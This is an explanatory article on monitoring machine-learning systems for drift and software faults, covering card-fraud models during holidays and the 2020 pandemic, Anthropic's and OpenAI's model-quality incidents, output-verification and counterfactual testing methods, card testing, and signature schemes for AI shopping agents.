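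This decision assumed that risk had not changed, although the labels were 15 days old on average. Allowing for a rise in risk of 0.007 percentage points a day would have pushed the total above 2%, and the company would have had to choose a lower threshold or review everything. In simulations where risk was already above the limit, the rule wrongly allowed automatic approval up to 99.96% of the time with no allowance and up to 4.06% of the time with the correct one. With an allowance 50% too large, the rule permitted only 1.2% of safe approvals, compared with 29.5% with the correct allowance.

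The workload was also uneven. Analysts reviewed 46% of the card payments on average, which is already more than most payment companies could afford, and in at least 5% of the hourly periods they had to review every payment.

Fraud losses can be large even when few payments are fraudulent. Among the automatically approved card payments, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of payments. A company that cares mainly about losses should therefore audit large payments more often, as Shekhar and colleagues do.

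### Short attacks and unnoticed fraud

Random audits are poorly suited to an attack that lasts an hour. If a company audits one payment in 200, an attack of 500 payments adds only two or three frauds to the sample. Each fraud found doubles the likelihood ratio, so it takes about seven in quick succession to raise an alarm. An attack of 5,000 payments would add about 25 frauds, but analysts would have to investigate them first, which Tax and colleagues report takes from minutes to days. The attack could be over before the audits reveal it.

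Audits can also miss fraud that the customer has not noticed. Someone who has paid a fake shop will tell an analyst that the payment is genuine, and may realize it was not only when the goods fail to arrive. If such scams double the true fraud rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, audits done soon after payment will still show 0.2%. The company can correct those labels when customers complain, but by then the estimate is weeks old.

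## How holidays and the 2020 pandemic changed payments

Random audits take days or weeks to reveal a change in fraud, so companies also need faster monitors that track the fraud model's inputs and scores. This is difficult because customers' habits keep changing. People shop differently on a Sunday than on a Monday, and the 2020 pandemic took only weeks to change how they paid.

### Telling one day's payments from another's

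In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measured how much payments in shops differed from day to day. They used Worldline data on Belgian cards for the 92 days from March to May 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a random forest to recognise which day a payment came from, using 20,000 payments from each day, then tested it on another 5,000 from each. The better it classified the payments, the more the two days differed.

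As the distance between two days, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For days A and B, TP and TN count the payments that the classifier correctly assigns to A and to B. FP counts the payments from B that it assigns to A, and FN counts the payments from A that it assigns to B. The distance is about 0 if the classifier guesses and 1 if it is perfect. If it correctly assigns 3,000 of the 5,000 payments from each day, the distance is (3,000² − 2,000²) / 5,000², or 0.2.

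A clustering program then put similar days together. It produced four groups, which matched the calendar almost perfectly:

| Group | Days |
|---|---|
| Working days | Most days from Monday to Thursday, and two Fridays |
| End of the week | Every Saturday, most Fridays, and the days before Labour Day and Ascension Day |
| Shops mostly closed | Every Sunday and four public holidays |
| School holidays | Most weekdays in the Easter school holidays |

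Lucas and colleagues also gave each day's group to a fraud model as an extra input. They trained the model on one week, left a week's gap for labels to arrive and tested it on the following week. Over five tests, the average AUPRC was 0.204 with the extra input and 0.199 without it, but AUPRC fell in two of the five. Without the extra input, AUPRC varied between 0.131 and 0.288 from week to week, so a gain of 0.005 could easily be chance. In two of the tests, the test week was in the school holidays and the training week was not, so the model could not have learned what the test week's group meant. The researchers warn that the gain might disappear in a model with better inputs, such as summaries of each card's past payments.

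### Comparing Mondays with Mondays

The groups are more useful for monitoring. Suppose an online shop receives 5,000 payments a day, and 10% of them come from new devices on weekdays and 16% at weekends. A monitor raises an alarm when this share changes by more than 4 percentage points. One Monday, an attack adds 350 payments from new devices, raising the share to about 16%.

| Day | Share from new devices | Change from the day before | Change from the same weekday in earlier weeks |
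|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Saturday | 16% | +6, false alarm | 0 |
| Sunday | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary Monday | 10% | −6, false alarm | 0 |
| Monday with the attack | 16% | 0, no alarm | +6, alarm |

Comparing each day with the day before gives two false alarms every week. It also misses the attack, because an attack on a Monday looks like an ordinary Sunday. Feedzai's SAMM has a milder form of this problem, because on a Monday morning its reference window runs from Friday to Sunday.

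Matching weekdays helped in the Belgian data. A day belonged to a different group from the day before in 43 of 91 cases, but to a different group from the same weekday a week earlier in only 22 of 85. Almost all of those 22 were around public or school holidays, so the monitor also needs a holiday calendar. Public holidays resembled Sundays, so the monitor could use recent Sundays as the reference instead of waiting a year for a matching day.

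Matching leaves less data to compare with. Using four earlier Saturdays also means going back a month, and the fraud model or the customers may have changed since then.

### The move to online payment

Spring 2020 had no comparable earlier period. The Federal Reserve's *Developments in Noncash Payments for 2019 and 2020* reports that the share of US card payments made remotely was 28.5% in 2019, then 31.6%, 40.1%, 35.5% and 37.7% in the four quarters of 2020. Remote payments include online purchases, telephone orders and regular bills. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the number of in-person payments fell by 19% and the number of remote payments rose by 18%, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Quarterly payments data for 2020 reflect pandemic's early impact* (2022).

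The average remote payment fell from $96 in 2019 to $86 in 2020. The Federal Reserve calculates that an additional 8.7 billion remote payments averaging $41 would produce this drop, which suggests that people were buying everyday goods remotely that they would normally have bought in a shop.

A standard drift alarm could have missed these changes. If a monitor had classified payments only as in-person or remote, the change from the first quarter to the second would have given a population stability index (PSI) of about 0.03, well below 0.1, the traditional threshold for a small change. The shift at a single bank or shop may have been much larger than the national shift.

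The rise in online spending was also largely temporary. Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues (2022), in *Back to Trend*, used Mastercard data for 47 economies and found that the online share of spending peaked at an average of 57% above its 2019 level. By April 2023 the share had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic trend in almost all of these economies. A company that adopted mid-2020 as its new reference period would therefore have needed to replace it again.

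### Did the fraud models break?

*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports on an August 2020 Bank of England survey of 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of the banks, or about nine, said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. The survey asked about all machine learning models, not just those for fraud. Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was economic upheaval such as rising unemployment, which matters more for loans than for card fraud. The banks reported only whether the effect was small or large, so the survey does not measure how many more mistakes the models made. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) nevertheless recommends more continuous monitoring.

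Most of the evidence on fraud models comes from companies describing their own products. FICO, whose software screens payments on about 2 billion cards, gave its account in Reuters' *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans* (October 2022). Online payments have historically carried more fraud, so the surge in online shopping raised FICO's fraud scores, which run from 1 to 999. At the usual threshold of 850, banks would have declined millions of genuine purchases. FICO's monitors flagged the surge, and its analysts advised US banks to review and reject only payments that scored above 900.

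FICO says that raising the threshold from 850 to 900 spared banks from reviewing 67% of the genuine payments above the old threshold. It also says that US banks detected 25% more fraud in the first six months of the pandemic than it would have expected. The first claim is plausible. It is harder to credit the new threshold for the extra fraud detected, because the old threshold already flagged every payment that the new one flags. The change could have helped banks find more fraud only if their analysts had previously had too many alerts to check.

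American Express had planned to launch a new fraud model in March 2020. Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021) describes how customers set off fraud alerts when they began buying in bulk and going from one unfamiliar supermarket to another. Staff manually overrode the old model for some kinds of payment while the modelling team overhauled the new one. The changes included new inputs that let the team analyse cardholders' replies to fraud alerts faster, which shortened the wait for some labels. The work took nearly a year instead of about three months, partly because of a shortage of cloud computing capacity.

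Other companies reported little trouble. A Mastercard executive said in Kahn's (2020) *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them* that people had moved online but the brands they bought and the amounts they spent had not changed much. A Feedzai executive said in FF News' *Cracking or coping?* that customers were mostly using the same merchants as before. About three months into the crisis, Feedzai wrote that it had not had to adjust its models or thresholds, and that alert rates and fraud detection had stayed the same.

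Feedzai's account has weaknesses. It describes both the alert rate and the number of alerts as stable, but they could not both have been stable while the number of payments fell steeply. Many fraud labels from those three months would not yet have arrived, so it was early to conclude that detection was unchanged. Feedzai's co-founder had also told Kahn in April that the company was retraining its models on recent data to deal with the new habits.

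Most models' scores on the French bank's payments fell between 2018 and 2020. This is independent evidence of damage, but the pandemic was not the only thing that changed in that period.

Mastercard and American Express could both be right, the first about most payments and the second about its alerts, because a fraud model flags so few payments. The example model in the first section flags 6,590 of a million payments, and 24% of those are fraud. Suppose the pandemic makes 1% of payments, all of them genuine, unusual enough for the model to flag them too. The other 99% are as recognisable as before, but the number of alerts rises to about 16,600 and precision falls from 24% to below 10%.

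### Fraud changed at the same time

The European Central Bank collects fraud figures from 20 card networks. According to its *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*, the value of card payments fell by 6.9% in 2020 and the value of fraud by 7.7%, so the fraud rate hardly changed, but the mix of fraud shifted towards remote payments. Fraud with the card present fell by 27.7%, and fraud on payments processed outside Europe's common payments area fell by around 30%. The figures imply that remote fraud fell by only 2% to 3%, which raised its share of all card fraud from about 80% to 84%.

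Other changes besides the pandemic contributed to this. Chip terminals were spreading and already reducing fraud with counterfeit cards. Europe was also introducing stricter authentication for online payments, which the ECB credits for much of a further fall in fraud in 2021. Tax and colleagues list a similar source of drift, in which updating a model that checks logins changes which criminals reach the payment model. The payments reaching a European fraud model in 2020 could therefore have changed because of customers' behavior, criminals' behavior and the new rules.

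Card fraud losses in Britain fell by 7% in 2020 to £574 million, while the number of cases rose by 3%, according to industry figures reported in Choose's *Payment card fraud major cause of losses in 2020*. Criminals also turned to authorised push payment fraud, in which they trick someone into sending them money. Losses from this fraud rose by 71% in the first half of 2021 and exceeded card fraud losses for the first time, according to the trade body UK Finance's *Half year fraud update 2021*. A monitor that covered only card payments would have recorded the fall in card losses but missed the rise in push payment fraud.

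A change in the fraud rate is hard to interpret when the mix of payments also changes. Visa's *How fraud is shifting and how to respond*, a 2020 guide from its consulting arm, advises banks to leave travel out when they compare online fraud rates from before and after the lockdowns. For example, if travel makes up 20% of online payments and has a fraud rate of 0.5%, while everything else has a rate of 0.1%, the overall rate is 0.18%. If travel stops, the overall rate falls to 0.1%, although no kind of payment has become safer.

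Fraud labels also became less reliable. Visa cites a press report that US cardholders were disputing payments at two to three times the previous level. Visa expected some customers to dispute genuine purchases because they were short of money, regretted buying something or did not recognise an online shop's name on their statement. If a company counted every dispute as fraud, it would have overestimated how much fraud had risen and trained its next model on genuine payments labelled as fraud.

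Some of the new fraud was hidden among the new honest payments. Feedzai's co-founder told Kahn that criminals had often used stolen cards to buy expensive things such as airline tickets. When those were no longer available, more of them bought groceries and other everyday goods. He called this "sugar and rice" fraud, which a fraud model is less likely to flag.

An alarm about online groceries in April 2020 could therefore have had both a harmless cause and a criminal one. Suppose a bank's online grocery payments rise from 10,000 to 40,000 a day, and the fraudulent ones among them from 5 to 80. More than 99% of the additional payments are honest, but the share of fraudulent payments has quadrupled from 0.05% to 0.2%. Making the model less strict about groceries would flag fewer honest payments but let more fraud through. From the model's inputs, the bank can tell only that grocery payments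 have multiplied. To detect the rise in risk with the likelihood-ratio test from the previous section, it would need about 3,600 random audits of grocery payments alone.

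## Software faults that lowered Claude's answer quality in 2025

Faults in a company's own software can set off alarms, as can outside events such as sales, pandemics and new kinds of fraud. Some of the best-documented recent cases of such faults involve language models. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude, Anthropic's language model, made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains what went wrong and why users noticed the problem before the company's own tests detected it.

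### Three faults in a month

Claude writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software discards the least likely ones and picks from the rest at random. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimised code.

| Fault | Began | Requests affected | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
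| Rare tokens got high probabilities | 25 August | Some to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published | 2 September |
| The likeliest token sometimes disappeared | 25 or 26 August | Some to Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published | 4 September |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long conversations. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it much more common. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others had no trouble.

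The second fault was a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It could put a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a program. Engineers found the error and undid the configuration change on 2 September.

A repair exposed the third fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token because two steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and identified different tokens as the most probable. They added a workaround. In late August 2025, they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, but only for some models and batch sizes. Turning on debugging tools could make it appear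 or disappear.

Engineers first saw this bug in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the bug as resolved on 9 September, but three days later the company added Opus 3 to the affected models after more user complaints. The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too as a precaution.

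### Why the tests missed the decline

Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and released them to a small group first. The benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. For example, Claude can make a syntax error, correct it, and still produce a program that passes the test.

A fault that affects few requests is also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose Claude normally solves 80% of a 1,000-question test, but only 60% of the questions that reach a wrong server. If 0.8% of the questions reach a wrong server, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while the standard error of the score is about 1.3 points. If 16% do, the expected fall is 3.2 points, which looks suspicious but could still be due to chance. A test that runs on separate servers would not detect a routing fault.

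User complaints did not point to one cause either, because the three faults had different symptoms and affected different models at different times. Anthropic knew complaints had jumped on 29 August but did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routine change. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones users had not reported, so they often lacked the examples needed to reproduce a fault.

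Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

### Later complaints about coding tools

Counting error messages is enough to detect some failures, such as the one on 2 June 2026, when several OpenAI services rejected requests or responded slowly for about two hours (OpenAI, 2026). Many faults leave no such evidence. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of 929 bugs in five programs for running language models. More than 35% of the bugs caused something other than a crash, such as wrong output or a program that stopped responding.

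Complaints can also have several causes at once. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI investigated reports that the company's programming tool, Codex, had got worse. The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved. It also trained models that used the software version, server group, hardware and other details to predict whether users would keep using Codex. These models and tests on each type of hardware pointed to slightly worse results on some older machines, which the team removed. A separate bug made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

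The team found no single large fault. Part of the explanation was that more Codex sessions relied on a feature that summarises a long conversation to make room for more, and tests showed that results got worse with each summary. An alarm about answer quality would therefore have reflected changes in how people used Codex as well as problems in the software.

Claude's answer quality declined again in March and April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in Claude Code and related products. One reduced how long Claude reasoned by default, and another told it to keep its answers short. The third was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning just once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

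Anthropic again got little warning from its evaluations. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction to be brief, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, scores on one of them fell by 3%. Human and automated code reviews missed the deletion bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The bug also made the system reprocess text that it would normally have kept in temporary storage, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner. A monitor that tracked how often the system reused stored text might have detected the bug without any assessment of answer quality.

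The Chinese company Zhipu built a monitor of this type, according to the news summary *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. Its GLM-5 models sometimes produced garbled or repetitive text under heavy load, and engineers eventually reproduced the problem in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. To generate text faster, the system guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. A very low acceptance rate suggests garbled text, while a rate near 100% suggests repetition. The monitor stops an answer if the accepted runs are shorter than 1.4 tokens once the answer has passed 128 tokens, or if the model accepts more than 96% of the guesses.

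### Signs of a fault in a payment system

Most stolen-card payments that go through are eventually labelled as fraud, so the payment company learns that it missed them. A language-model company may never learn that an answer was poor, because the user may just ask again or not realise it. But fraud labels arrive too late to be the main way of finding a software fault.

In both deployed AI and payment fraud detection, a fault often starts with a software release and affects only the requests that go through a particular server, software version or data field. Suppose a payment company assigns payments at random to ten servers and updates one of them, and the overall share of flagged payments then rises from 0.7% to 1.3%. If the update is faulty, the share might be 6.7% on that server and still 0.7% on the other nine. A sale or an attack would raise the share on all ten, because random assignment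 gives every server a similar mix of payments.

Comparing servers can mislead if each server handles a different country, because an attack in one country would look like a fault on its server. The comparison also fails if every server uses the same faulty data. The company then has to check the data fields, for example to find out when blanks first appeared and which program fills in that field. Release dates are useful but not conclusive. For example, Claude's routing fault was already more than three weeks old when the change of 29 August made it widespread.

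Another way to find a fault is to repeat a calculation on a system that is known to work. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed this check for language models. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, they gave the live system and the trusted one the same random numbers. Each system adds a random amount to every token's raw score and picks the token with the highest total. The trusted system then calculates

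gap = total for the token it would pick − total for the token the live system picked

The gap is zero if the two agree, as they did for more than 98% of tokens. Rounding causes small gaps even when nothing is wrong, so the check averages over many tokens. After 300 tokens, it could detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely options, regardless of their probabilities. The average gap revealed this bug in one model, but not in another when they allowed for normal differences between types of chip. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps made the bug detectable there too.

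Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, so it would also have to allow for such differences. But the check could work even for an intermittent bug, because the trusted system has to be correct but does not have to reproduce the bug.

The check is simpler for a fraud model because it normally gives the same inputs the same score. A payment company can rescore a sample of recent payments and investigate any difference too large to be rounding error. It also has to recalculate the inputs from the original payment messages, because if the live system recorded a €60 purchase as €6,000, rescoring the recorded amount would repeat the mistake.

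### Reproducing the change on labelled data

These checks can locate a fault, but they do not measure how much it harms the model, and customers may have changed at the same time. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing both the fault and the change in customers on old, labeled data.

The main example is a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It might also fall because a program fails to match some users with their listening history and records zero for them. The model's predictions then change even though those users are as likely to leave as before.

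Leest and colleagues tested two existing ways to estimate performance without new labels. Importance weighting gives old users more weight if they resemble current ones, which assumes that the users have changed. Optimal transport pairs current users with old ones and carries over the old labels, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

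| What changed | Assuming F1 stayed the same | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded listening became zero for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened, it was better to assume that performance had not changed.

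The new method reproduces each change separately. Suppose the shop's country is suddenly missing from 60% of payments, and more customers are paying by phone. The company would

1. take old labelled payments, remove the country from a random 60% and fill the gap as the live system does
2. weight these payments to match today's mix of phones and other devices, leaving the country out of the comparison because it is unreliable
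3. run the fraud model on them and use the old labels to estimate its current precision and recall
4. repeat the test with the country restored, to estimate how much a repair would help.

The company needs to know what went wrong in its data processing, which it can't tell from the inputs alone. It can find out from records of whether each lookup succeeded, how old the data were and which software version produced them.

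Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets and on three more with records in time order, covering subscriptions, trip durations and loans. They introduced faults such as missing values, outdated data and faulty conversions. Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimate. With missing values, the average error in F1 on the twelve datasets was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting, 12.2 for optimal transport and 4.8 for assuming no change. On the loan data, assuming no change in F1 did slightly better than the new method.

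Matching the current population also improved the average estimate of a repair's benefit for every dataset, type of fault and measure the researchers reported. These tests assumed they had correctly identified every fault. When they added four faults at once and identified only some of them, the estimates got worse, but the method still beat importance weighting as long as it included at least one of the four.

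### Twelve weeks at a music service

The researchers then tracked the subscription model over twelve weeks of real data with five added faults. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so a team would have had to choose repairs without them.

In week 6, correcting a faulty list of payment types would have helped most. A failed lookup had also removed profile details for many users, but repairing it would hardly have helped. In week 9, the most helpful repair was to a program that had changed the units for amounts of money. The method identified this repair but underestimated its benefit. Without the adjustment for current users, the repair appeared slightly harmful. By week 12, refreshing outdated listening data would have lowered F1, because the loss of recall would have outweighed the gain in precision.

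The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The added faults did not cause the fall, and the share of users leaving had almost doubled in a week. Leest and colleagues did not establish the reason. Their weighting assumes that users who match on the unaffected inputs are otherwise the same as before, including in their risk of leaving, so it cannot reproduce a change in that risk. Like Mastercard's error predictor, it would therefore miss new payment fraud that looks like honest purchases.

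## Card-testing bots and AI shopping agents

Suppose an online shop receives 3,000 extra small payments one evening, nearly all from five new devices. Criminals may be running a program that tries out stolen card numbers, which is known as card testing. Or an AI company may have just connected its shopping agent, a program that buys things for real customers. Both kinds of traffic are fast, automated and unlike the traffic the fraud model was trained on, but the shop needs to block the card testing without blocking the real customers' purchases.

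### Signs of card testing

Criminals with a list of stolen cards don't know which ones still work, so they use a program to try each card with a small payment or save it to an account. As Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* explains, cardholders are less likely to notice small charges, and saving a card usually leaves no trace on their statement. Disputes therefore reveal only part of an attack.

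A single €1 payment looks ordinary, so payment companies search for patterns across many payments. J.P. Morgan's *What is card testing?* lists sudden rises in declined payments and in the number of different cards tried per minute from the same device, internet address or small set of sessions. The reasons for the declines can also help reveal card testing. According to Stripe's *What is card testing fraud?*, some of the card numbers belong to nobody, although their first digits match a real bank, and others are real but come with the wrong expiry date. If most of the card numbers declined in an hour start with the same digits, a program may be working through one bank's range.

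Each pattern can also have an innocent cause:

| Pattern | In card testing | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Many cards from one device or address | One program is working through a list | An office network or a shopping agent's servers |
| Many declines | Many cards are cancelled or don't exist | A bank's system is down, or the shop is retrying failed payments |
| Wrong expiry dates | The program is guessing | Subscriptions renew at the end of the month, after some cards have expired |
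| Many cards from one bank | The program is trying related numbers | The bank is running a promotion |

Stripe warns that a shop's own retries can look like card testing if they come in extreme bursts and rarely succeed. But retries normally involve cards the shop has charged before, while card testing involves many cards new to the shop.

Counting payments per device can reveal an attack that a general drift test misses. In an earlier example, 5,000 card-testing payments among a million ordinary ones gave a population stability index of only 0.0002. If those payments came from 50 devices, each device made an average of 100 that day, while most customers make one or two. But an attack can use thousands of devices, and Stripe advises against relying on any single clue.

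### Stripe's detection figures

Between February and August 2022, criminals flooded shops with card tests. At the peak, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. In response, it limited how many requests its systems would accept in a short time and cut the time to launch an updated model from a day or two to an hour. Stripe also had to develop its own way of labelling card tests, because the card networks don't label them.

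In 2025, Stripe announced a foundation model trained on tens of billions of payments. It said the model had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight". The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, reports that the rate rose from 59% to 97%, which means the share of missed attacks fell from 41% to 3%. The model combines the recent activity of the buyer, card, device and shop, so it can use patterns that no single payment contains.

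These figures depend on Stripe's own labels, so they leave out any attack that Stripe never recognised. Stripe also gave no false alarm rate, so the model's precision is unknown. For example, if 1% of unusual bursts of payments are attacks, and a model detects 97% of the attacks but flags 1% of the harmless bursts, about half of its alarms are false.

### Visa's monthly limits

Visa calls automated card testing "enumeration" and sets a limit on how much of it a shop may let through to the network. Under the rules that Visa (2025) introduced that June, a shop exceeds the limit if it has at least 300,000 enumerated attempts in a month and

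enumerated attempts / all authorisation attempts ≥ 20%

Both approved and declined attempts count. Visa's own scoring system decides which attempts are enumerated, according to the payment company Solidgate.

A shop with 1 million ordinary attempts a month would exceed the limit after 300,000 enumerated ones, or 23% of the total. A shop with 5 million ordinary attempts could receive almost 1.25 million enumerated ones before exceeding it. A small shop with 10,000 ordinary attempts and 200,000 enumerated ones would stay within the limit, even though 95% of its traffic would be card testing. A shop therefore needs its own, much faster alarm.

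Visa also requires a shop's reported fraud and disputes together to stay below 2.2% of its settled online and other remote payments. In April 2026 it cut this limit to 1.5% in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region. The limit applies only to shops with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, from the payment company Checkout.com, gives the fee for repeated breaches as $8 for each later dispute or fraud report.

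### How much shopping agents buy

Few reliable figures exist for purchases by agents. Visa (2025) reported that AI-driven traffic to US shopping sites had grown by more than 4,700% in a year, but traffic includes visits that don't lead to a purchase. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops, cites a Visa finding from April 2026 that nearly 47% of US shoppers used AI agents for at least one shopping activity, which could be comparing prices. Visa also forecast millions of agent purchases by the 2026 holiday season.

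In Stripe's *Preparing for agent-to-agent commerce*, a speaker from Amazon Web Services gave a much higher figure, 100 million agent transactions, without naming a source. The total may include tiny payments that agents make for data or software. Forrester's *Stripe Sessions 2026* (2026) described the agent economy as still small. However, a single shop's traffic could change overnight if a popular agent started to use it.

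Fraud rates have been "near zero" since Stripe launched its agent payment service with retailers such as Coach and Ashley Furniture, according to Sadanani's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*. This early result is encouraging, but Sadanani does not give the number of payments, and some disputes may not have arrived yet. The result also covers only purchases through Stripe's service, not those by agents that visit a shop's website on their own.

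Fraud systems have long used mouse movements, window size and device battery level to recognise human customers, but Sadanani notes that these signals disappear when an AI agent buys. Stripe relies instead on what it already knows about the customer and card from other shops. Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* describes another response from 2026, a score for how likely it is that a malicious bot made a payment.

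Agents can also produce one of the main signs of card testing. Mastercard explains that an agent pays with a token, a substitute number that looks like a card number to the shop and may work only once. If 500 customers use the same agent platform, the shop could receive 500 unfamiliar card numbers from a few servers, even if many of the customers have bought there before.

Visa warns that bot detection can block real purchases by agents. Mastercard says the same of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Neither company says how often this happens. It would be hard to measure, because a blocked purchase never gets a fraud label and the agent may buy from another shop.

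### How agents identify themselves

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their internet address and the name they give in each request. But anyone can copy a name, and agents often run on rented servers whose addresses change. A proposed web standard called Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures instead:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
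2. The agent uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the shop's domain and the time.
3. The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Visa and Mastercard both built their agent schemes on this method. Visa vets each agent before giving it a key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) describes how Mastercard registers agents and gives them payment tokens that identify a purchase as an agent's. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) explains how Cloudflare checks the signatures on behalf of shops. Each request carries a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a random number that Cloudflare accepts only once, so it rejects copies of a signed request.

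The system can still block legitimate agents. In its guide, Mastercard tells shops to reject any signature valid for more than eight minutes. But the guide's example of a Mastercard request has a signature valid for an hour, and the sample code does not accept the tag in that request. A shop that copied the code would reject agents that followed the example. On the shop's monitor, this software fault would look like a surge in suspicious bots.

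### What a signature proves

According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the September draft of the standard, a valid signature proves that someone with a key published at the given web address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not prove that the agent is honest or that the customer authorised the purchase.

| Question | Does a valid signature answer it? |
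|---|---|
| Which platform's key signed the request? | Yes |
| Is the platform trustworthy? | No, this depends on vetting by Visa, Mastercard or the shop |
| Did the cardholder approve the purchase? | No, this needs separate evidence |
| Has anyone changed the order? | Only if the signature covers the order details |
| Is this a copy of an earlier request? | Only if the shop also checks for reuse |

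Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* makes the broader claim that the check ensures a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. Visa's vetting, not the signature, establishes that the source is trustworthy. The signature shows only that the parts the agent signed are unaltered. In Lohe and Allen's example, those parts are the shop's domain and the page address, not the contents of an order. Visa's scheme has further signatures for the customer's identity and payment details.

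The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, deliberately kept the standard narrow. IETF's *WG Action* (2025), which set up the working group, excludes identifying the agent's user, rating bots' reputations and defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions. The group planned to submit its main specification for approval in April 2026, but the specification was still a working draft in September.

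Mastercard and Google are trying to fill one of these gaps with Verifiable Intent, a system they released in March 2026. It creates a tamper-resistant record of the customer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. The record could help settle a dispute over whether the agent bought the wrong thing. It would be less useful if a criminal had taken over the customer's account, because the instructions would appear to come from the customer.

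Someone who steals an agent's private key can also produce valid signatures. The platform can remove the matching public key from its web address, but each shop will accept signatures made with the stolen key until it next updates its copy of the public key.

A missing signature is weak evidence of card testing. Mastercard tells shops not to treat agents as malicious just because they are unregistered, since many customers run open-source agents themselves. Meunier and Major go further, writing that a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender. But if 95% of honest payments and 99% of card tests were unsigned, a missing signature would slightly raise the odds of card testing, multiplying them by 99/95, or about 1.04.

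### Evidence that separates an attack from a harmless change

**Concentration.** A sale usually brings in thousands of customers on thousands of devices, while a simple card-testing program may use only a few. The shop should measure concentration among the extra payments alone. Suppose a shop that normally receives 100,000 payments gets 3,000 more, and 2,700 of those come from five devices. Those devices account for 90% of the extra payments but only 2.6% of all payments. Concentration is much weaker evidence of card testing when a shopping agent or office network sends many people's payments through the same servers.

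**Links between accounts.** Accounts that appear unrelated may share a device, an internet address or an unusual email domain. Stripe's *How AI changes the fight against fraud* gives the extreme example of one user who created more than 86,000 accounts at an AI company and never made a legitimate payment. Names and email addresses are less helpful now that criminals use AI to invent convincing ones.

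A card's history can mislead a shop that considers it alone, because a stolen card may have years of ordinary purchases by its real owner. The shop learns more by checking whether the card has appeared before with the current device, email address or agent account.

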